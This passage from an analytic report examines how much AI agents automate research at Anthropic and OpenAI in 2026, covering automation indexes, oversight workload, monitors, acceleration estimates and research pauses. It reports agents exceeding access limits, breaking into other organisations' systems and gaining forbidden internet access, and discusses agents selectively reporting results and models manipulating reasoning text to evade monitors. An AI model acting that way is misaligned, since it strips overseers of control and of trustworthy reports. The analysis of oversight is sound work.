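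Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. This gap appeared in every kind of work and every band of task value. It narrowed when Anthropic adjusted for task type, task value, month, the user's occupation and the model together. After the adjustment, each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% from novice to expert, compared with 140% before.

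More expert users also had better results. By Anthropic's strictest measure of success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users from the middle of the expertise scale upwards. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. So a user who knows what a correct result looks like seems to contribute a good deal, even if Claude writes all the code. However, Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could explain part of the pattern. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has few reasons to correct the user, and this could make the user look more expert.

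Few of these users are likely to be AI researchers. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions, and software and data work was the largest group, followed by business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science. Researchers could make a larger or smaller share of the decisions than these users do, because they often don't know in advance what a good answer will look like, whereas a developer who wants a payment page usually knows what the finished page should do. The study also leaves out work that agents do with no user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Claude presumably makes more of the decisions in that work.

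### Less autonomy than the models could handle

People may be keeping decisions that an agent could already make well, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence comes partly from how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because it rose steadily, without jumping when new models were released, Anthropic infers that people were gradually using autonomy that existing models could already handle.

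Anthropic saw something similar among its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Both trends have other possible causes. Anthropic was improving the product throughout, and users may have brought it more ambitious projects. The longest stretches got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. A better model would also explain why staff intervened less, even if no one had held back before.

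Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but cautions that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long Claude runs. The estimate also assumes a 50% success rate. Someone who handed over a five-hour job would get nothing usable half the time, and might sensibly prefer to check every twenty minutes. Whether the overhang is real therefore depends on how many failures a user will accept, which may be very few for research that feeds into the next model.

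Users changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

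The pattern differs for software that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people check individual actions least in the work where an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

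### Automation levels across Anthropic

A session is a small part of a research programme, so Anthropic built the R&D Automation Index to cover the whole company. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are the most detailed. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task's automation level on Epoch's scale.

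In August, 26% of work was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. People at Anthropic still usually direct the work closely.

The change may have been less abrupt than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose the tasks' underlying levels follow a bell curve that moved upwards without changing its width. If 90% of tasks were past the AL3 line and 26% past the AL4 line in August, and 1% were past the AL4 line in February, the average task rose by slightly less than one level, which is still a lot for six months. But many tasks that crossed the AL4 line may have moved only from close direction to slightly looser direction.

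The percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and choosing the architecture of the next model could count the same as tidying log files. If categories were weighted by hours worked, the quickest decisions would barely affect the percentage. Both methods measure how much of the work AI leads, but not how much depends on that work.

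Written records also capture some kinds of work more fully than others. An agent logs everything it does, while two managers who drop a project over lunch may leave only a one-line message, so the index could miss some of the decisions that people still make. The Claude judge might also be biased, giving Claude too much credit, or too little if it were stricter about work that resembles its own. Human raters could check for this by scoring a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly and let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

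After an 11-week outside investigation, METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work largely as an assistant to human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control of the process. This fits an index with most work at AL3 and none at AL5. METR studied the pace of progress and did not rate the same tasks, so its conclusion can't be used to check the 26%.

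### What agents produce at OpenAI

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into the six phases on Epoch's task list and measured output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, especially in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

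This suggests that people keep most of the planning, but token counts are a poor measure of planning. A program that trains a model can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while the decision to train the model takes one sentence. Even if an agent wrote all of a project's code and made every important choice, planning would still be a tiny part of its output.

The measure also leaves out what people write. Suppose a team's agents produce a million tokens a day, including 1,000 tokens of plans, and the team's researchers write another 1,000 tokens of plans. Planning is 0.1% of the agents' output, but the agents wrote half of the team's plans. OpenAI would need to compare agents' planning with people's to show who does more. Its statement that people set priorities and judge which results to pursue is more direct evidence, although nobody outside the company has tested it.

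Researchers have clearly delegated troubleshooting to agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. A person who fixes a colleague's experiment sometimes realizes that the experiment was a bad idea and can say so. The records don't show whether agents do the same.

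People stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person four to eight hours. Agents completed the rest without help. The count includes only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, so it probably overrepresents work with a clear test of success.

An intervention could be a single word of approval or a complete change of approach. Suppose an agent asks which of two folders holds the data, and the researcher tells it, though the agent could have found the answer itself. In another session, the researcher notices that an agent is about to report a gain that comes from a faulty comparison, which would have misled the whole team. OpenAI's figure counts both interventions the same way.

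### From leading a task to controlling research

Whether the person supervising an AL4 task is in control depends partly on how much the prompt leaves the agent to decide. An agent told to "find out whether training on the best documents last helps" has been given a question to answer, while one told to "find a way to make training more efficient" can choose the question. Because an agent could lead either task, the index can't show whether a rise in AL4 work means that people are giving Claude longer tasks or letting it set some of the direction of research.

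Agents also write some of the prompts. OpenAI's count of agents running at once includes subagents, which other agents start and instruct. A researcher who sends one request may start twenty agents working from instructions she has never seen.

Agents can also influence decisions that people make. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason, in about 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user decides, but Claude has already chosen which options to mention. A researcher who knows the field may notice that the best option is missing, but one who doesn't will pick from the list, and the session record will show this as a human decision.

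Accepting a result raises a similar problem. In the document-order test, the researcher can reject the agent's report, but she usually judges it from what the agent chose to include. If the agent tried twelve ways of ranking documents and reported only the best, she might approve a gain that is mostly luck. She could catch this by reading the full log or asking for a fresh run. Otherwise, her approval depends on the agent's honesty about what it did.

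The number of decisions someone makes is also a poor measure of their influence, because a few decisions can matter more than all the rest. Suppose a project has ten planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, and the user makes the same share of each kind as in the Claude Code study. She would make seven planning decisions and 18 execution decisions, a quarter of the total. The next table shows how her share of the influence changes if each planning decision matters more than each execution decision.

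| Weight of a planning decision compared with an execution decision | User's share of the influence |
|---|---|
| The same | 25% |
| 10 times as much | 46% |
| 50 times as much | 62% |

Her share can't exceed 70% in this example because all planning decisions have the same weight. In practice, some matter more than others. The choice of question might matter as much as the other nine planning decisions together. She would then have 83% of the influence over planning if she chose the question and 39% if Claude did, even though she makes seven of the ten decisions in both cases. The average from the Claude Code study is compatible with either case.

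This favours human control at the companies, up to a point. If people at OpenAI decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, they could direct the research while agents led nearly every other task. A company might make only a few dozen such decisions in a year, so who made them would barely affect an index of hundreds of task categories.

Small decisions can still determine the large ones. Agents in the tests on unpublished NeurIPS questions gave up on ambitious ideas after trying them on small or hand-picked datasets. The choice of dataset for a quick trial, which looks like execution, decided which ideas the agents kept. A research director who sees only those ideas chooses from a list that thousands of such decisions have already shortened. She would need to know how the agents dropped the other ideas before she could be sure that she was setting the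 direction.

### Approval when people cannot keep up

Supervision takes time, and the amount of work to supervise is growing faster than the number of supervisors. In August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. According to an internal study that Anthropic published in October, agents working interactively with its staff ran for six times as many hours as the staff worked. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that running time isn't the same as useful work. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

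Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Even so, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If that share applied to the same sessions as the sixfold figure, an employee with an eight-hour day would have agents working for 48 hours and waiting for 192, equivalent to ten sessions open around the clock.

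The waiting shows that people still hold up the work, and so that they still have some power over it. It also gives them a strong reason to let go. If staff answered agents fast enough to cut the waiting from 80% of session time to 60%, the agents would get twice as much done in each session hour. Delegating routine decisions would achieve that, but so would approving results without reading them. An outside observer who saw only the approvals and the faster pace couldn't tell which had happened. (Some of the waiting costs nothing, of course, because people leave sessions open overnight.)

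A reviewer who can't read everything may still catch most of the serious mistakes if something directs her to them. Suppose agents produce 40 results a day, four of them faulty, and a careful reading catches 80% of the faults. She would catch 3.2 faults a day on average if she read all 40, but only 0.8 if she had time for ten and picked them at random. If a monitoring program picked the ten and included 70% of the faulty results among them, she would catch 2.2. Most of the difference between the last two figures comes from the monitor, so whoever decides what it looks for may have more control over the research than the person who approves the results.

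Anthropic already depends on monitors in this way. Its main agent platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time in August, and its online monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. At ten seconds each, a person could check about 58,000 decisions in a 160-hour working month, so checking them all would take more than 17,000 people. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. People reviewed about 50 transcripts a week, or one for every four or five million decisions.

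Those numbers would make approval of every action meaningless, and Anthropic argues against requiring it. In its view, oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters. This standard is reasonable but demanding, because a researcher has to find out that something is wrong, understand it well enough to correct it, and do so before other work depends on it. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users shows that they do step in, but not how many serious mistakes they missed.

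*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep up as AI takes over more research. It proposes tracking both how much of the work AI does and how this affects oversight. A company could do some of this by planting known faults among the results its agents submit. If reviewers approved 16 of 20 planted faults, they would be exercising little control over the results, even if a person had signed off on every one. The company could also test choices of research direction by having an agent recommend a project that senior staff had already judged a waste of chips, then seeing whether anyone turned it down.

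## Work records: whether research has sped up

A research organisation can hand nearly all its execution to agents without getting better models any sooner. To speed up progress, the extra code and agent time must produce more finished experiments, some of those experiments must yield improvements, and those improvements must make it into the next model. The gains shrink along the way, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about the early steps but much less about the later ones.

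### Code, agent time and experiments

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and the company's leaders have put its share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

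Some of the extra code does things that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but presumably nobody had made them earlier because they weren't worth four years of an engineer's time.

Thomas Kwa of METR has analyzed what the eightfold figure implies about researchers' productivity, though he presents the analysis as his own opinion and some of his colleagues dispute it. If every piece of code still needs as much planning, discussion and review as before, Amdahl's law applies, and an engineer who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her output. She could reach eight times the output only if she spent at least seven-eighths of her time coding in 2024. That seems too high, so agents have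 probably also sped up some of the other work, and some of the new code probably gets less thought or matters less.

The gain is larger if extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a standard economic formula, eight times as much code raises total output 2.8-fold if coding has half the weight in research, but only 1.5-fold if it has one-fifth. Research could therefore be going less than twice as fast even with an eightfold increase in code.

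OpenAI measures activity by how long its agents run. Until June 2026, they ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran 3.1 hours for every hour staff worked. This ratio measures time, not output, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the ratio comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human working day, which several agents can accumulate by running at the same time.

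An hour of agent time can be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's. Suppose a researcher sets six agents to look for the same bug and each runs for four hours. They log three workdays to fix one bug, which a colleague might have found in an afternoon. But Claude's two hours on the crashing training jobs at Anthropic replaced two to three days of human work. Total runtime could even fall as agents improve, because agents that worked twice as fast would need half as many hours for the same tasks.

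Individuals also differ widely from the average. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day in August, at the prices outside customers pay, while those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A few heavy users could account for much of the 3.1.

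The number of experiments is a closer measure of research results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly. If a researcher went from ten experiments a month to 20 after her share of the chips doubled, the agents might have contributed nothing, or she might have needed them to use the extra chips. Dividing experiments by computing power wouldn't fully settle this, because the ratio also rises when people run smaller experiments. A count of the experiments that changed what the company did next would be more useful. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures.

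### Shorter waits

The evidence that feedback has got faster is mostly anecdotal. Claude's fix for the crashing training jobs probably got many people at Anthropic their results days earlier, but it is a single incident that the company chose as an illustration. OpenAI's evidence, a fall in requests for technical help, covers far more people. A researcher who asks an agent why her experiment crashed doesn't have to wait for a colleague to be free, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that has picked up the missing requests. But OpenAI counted posts rather than hours, so the saving could be ten minutes per experiment or two days.

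When agents succeed more often, researchers wait less for a working result, even if the agents work no faster. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a researcher would have needed about 3.8 attempts per success at the earlier rate and 1.3 at the later one. If each attempt took three hours, the average wait would have fallen from nearly 12 hours to about four. The actual saving is probably smaller, because Claude is likely to fail again at a task it has failed once, and a person then takes over. The rise in the success rate is also uncertain, because a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changed over time.

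Neither company appears to have published how long it takes to get from an idea to an improvement in a main model. That figure would be the most useful, because it includes every delay. OpenAI describes the steps: researchers design the improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and put the winning ideas into a core training run. A company could publish the median number of days for each step without describing the ideas.

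The closest public evidence concerns whole models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one each in July, August to September and September to October 2026. That is a throughput of one model every month or two, but latency could be much longer. If each model took four months to train and a new run started every month, one would still finish every month. To measure latency, outsiders would need to know when each run started and when staff first used the resulting model in their own research.

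### Where the extra work gets held up

Automation has only partly relieved the bottleneck in code review at Anthropic. The company tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of them. Suppose the amount of code grows eightfold and the number of serious bugs per line stays the same. If the automated reviewer catches a third of the bugs, human reviewers have 5.3 times as many to find as before. It would have to catch seven out of eight to keep their workload constant.

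The same surge has occurred on shared services. GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, received about a billion code submissions in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate. The amount of useful software programmers produce is unlikely to have grown that much.

Studies of software development outside the AI companies also find a large increase in activity. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone still has to accept, had doubled among 802 developers. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before. A research laboratory differs from a software business because researchers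 can learn from a failed experiment, while an unfinished app is of no use to customers. But in both, people have to decide which of many easily produced attempts deserve further work.

Safety checks may also hold up research. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring. Companies monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning the agents write out as they work, and Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate the text. If he is right, faster coding will bring companies sooner to the limit set by monitoring, but it won't raise that limit.

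### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Estimates of how close Anthropic was to this threshold changed considerably during 2026.

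In February, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly addressed whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, in which the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50% within three months. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR also objected that showing a model can't replace a researcher doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, because AI systems that handled all the execution could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction. It recommended tracking more direct measures, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

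*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

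Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

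Later estimates came from the company's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models) and from METR's 11-week assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites the one for Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate, 2026 | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
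|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index with newer unreleased models, in METR's assessment | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
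| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and its judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The benchmark index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate.

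Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on whether acceleration from all causes counts, or only the part due to AI. METR's central estimate is about 2 for all causes and slightly less for the part due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where it stands, according to ETV Bharat. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so a confident answer either way would need better evidence than is now public.

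The 80% is the least certain part. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for so long. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI's contribution must have grown at about the time the others faded, while the index kept rising fairly steadily. That is possible but something of a coincidence, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might explain it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which drew on about 15 interviews with key staff and extensive internal data.

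The index could also mislead. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. A single jump can also look like a lasting change. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 13, it gains 28 points that year, 1.9 times the usual rate, and then goes back to 15. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. The newer internal models make that harder to believe because they continue the steeper line, but they cover only a few months.

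### A steadier trend among public models

Epoch AI's public index shows much less change. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That difference is too small to confidently call an acceleration, let alone a doubling.

The two indexes cover different things. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, so one company could speed up a good deal before the trend changed. Epoch also can't count a model until it is released. Suppose a company's internal progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and over the same year the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from one month to seven. The public then sees only six months of the faster progress, which is 15 points, the same as before. Longer safety testing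 or restrictions on powerful models could cause such a delay. But delay can't fully explain the difference between the indexes, since Anthropic's own estimate was already 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models.

The trend can also stay steady while the research loop speeds up, if the problems get harder. Suppose each new point on the index takes 50% more research effort every year. A company can keep a constant pace by adding enough staff and chips to provide 50% more effort each year. If it then increases them by only 20%, but agents make everyone 25% more productive, total effort still grows by 50%. The graph would look the same as before, though without the agents it would bend downwards.

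Similarly, agents inside the research loop might cut the time it takes to build an experiment from four days to a few hours, so researchers get results sooner. But if the company's main training run can include only five new ideas every three months, the extra results mostly give the company more ideas to choose from. They improve the next model only if the best five ideas are better than before.

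### How strong the loop is

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argues that AI already helps to improve itself, but that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

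*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarises Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research. He also expects each gain in AI capability to produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress to need exponentially more computing power and money. In September 2026, he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

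His reading of OpenAI's data is reasonable, since people still often step in on the longer tasks. But the limits on what agents do alone don't show how much they contribute, because according to METR, agents at Anthropic speed up research mainly by assisting people. His point about the pace is weaker after METR's report, which came out two months later and drew on models he could not have known about.

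The argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He attributes this to persistence and a supply of easy gains that people had neglected. The comparison fits research whose results can be clearly scored much better than it fits choosing a research direction.

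Naam's estimate and METR's can be compared using the ratio R from Burtsev's model, in which a loop sustains itself when R is above 1. If R stays constant below 1 and a company's staff and chips grow steadily, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − R). If Naam's measure of strength means the same thing as R, a loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has an R between 0.1 and 0.2.

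| Estimate | R | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Value needed to explain AI's share of METR's acceleration | 0.44 | 1.8 times |
| Calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

A large speedup, such as a doubling of the pace, doesn't require a runaway loop. If AI can hold progress at 1.8 times its earlier pace, the loop is considerably stronger than Naam thinks, but less than half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. METR's upper estimate of a threefold acceleration, with the same 80% due to AI, would require an R of about 0.6.

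Naam could still be right if the boost is temporary. Suppose agents doubled the effective size of a research team in one year and then stopped improving. Progress would run at nearly twice its old pace at first, then slow down as the team used up the easier ideas. So a loop with an R of 0.15 could produce the figures METR saw in October 2026. METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the result. If the boost is temporary, the pace at Anthropic should drift back towards the earlier trend as long as its staff, chips and agents don't improve unusually fast. A loop near the threshold would keep the pace at twice the old one or push it higher.

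## The 2026 pauses as a test of who can stop the loop

The faster a research loop runs, the less time people have to stop it when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their research in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much control people have in practice. Nobody designed the pauses as experiments, and nearly all the figures come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which agents got past their access limits and, in July, broke into other organisations' systems.

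### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart.

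For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

New restrictions followed on August 7. OpenAI had found that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at the critical level needs stronger protection even during development. Astra had to run in more secure research environments, and Astra jobs that couldn't meet the new standard stopped. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to those environments first, so the restrictions changed which research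 went ahead as well as how much.

The largest planned reinforcement-learning run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. If the hold on the large run began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days.

### Where the chips went

In the week after August 7, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. We can calculate the groups' relative sizes from these percentages. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the restrictions, they lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models started with about 293 units.

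| | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The compute "moved rather than stopped," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Astra's share of it fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only 2%.

Pausing work on one model therefore did little to reduce total computing use. Researchers who couldn't use Astra could test their ideas on another model, and some of what they learned might later improve Astra. They probably still lost more than 2% of their progress, because they had presumably chosen Astra expecting to learn more from it, and results from a weaker model don't always hold for a stronger one.

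The July shutdown, by contrast, sharply reduced reinforcement-learning compute, because many teams depended on the same container service and had to rework their methods. So a company that wants to slow all its research has to restrict something every project needs, such as shared services or chips. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its data and argues that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the compute that new controls free up.

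The August figures cover only the reinforcement-learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, for a single week, and exclude pretraining and the agents that write code for researchers. The 59.2% fall is measured from a level that the July restrictions had already affected, when most of the Astra compute went to testing new safeguards, so it doesn't show how far Astra work fell below normal. Other models might have received more chips that week anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" researchers switching models, which matches what the researchers told colleagues. Chip counts also don't show how many experiments the restrictions delayed or how much later the next model arrived.

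Permanent safeguards could reduce work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that would cut the monitored work by about 17% all year, whereas the two-week pause lasted about 4% of a year.

### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

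Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a strong rule because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. But if the September alert was of this kind, the teams stopped the run more than an hour and a half late, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

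OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. This was broader than the August restrictions, since researchers couldn't switch to another equally capable model. They could presumably still use weaker ones, but there seem to be no public figures on what OpenAI used the chips for this time.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So people decided when to restart, but some of their evidence came from AI systems.

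OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the three weeks before that, outsiders could not tell from its announcements that the pause was over. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have had the same problem.

### A cancelled release and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one in the September incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

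Cancelling a release affects the research loop much less than pausing training does. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to keep improving the underlying model. Staff can also use an unreleased model in their research. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which suggests that a model could fall short of it and still be acceptable for internal work.

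Anthropic reported in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The company still finished training two unreleased models between August and October, though the pause may have delayed them.

In all of these cases, the company made the decision itself. Within OpenAI, automated monitors raise the alarm, on-call staff can halt an activity, and the company's leaders presumably decide about whole classes of models. The July and September incidents show that OpenAI can stop work, but that this depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI learned of the July compromise only after it had happened.

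### What outsiders can see and stop

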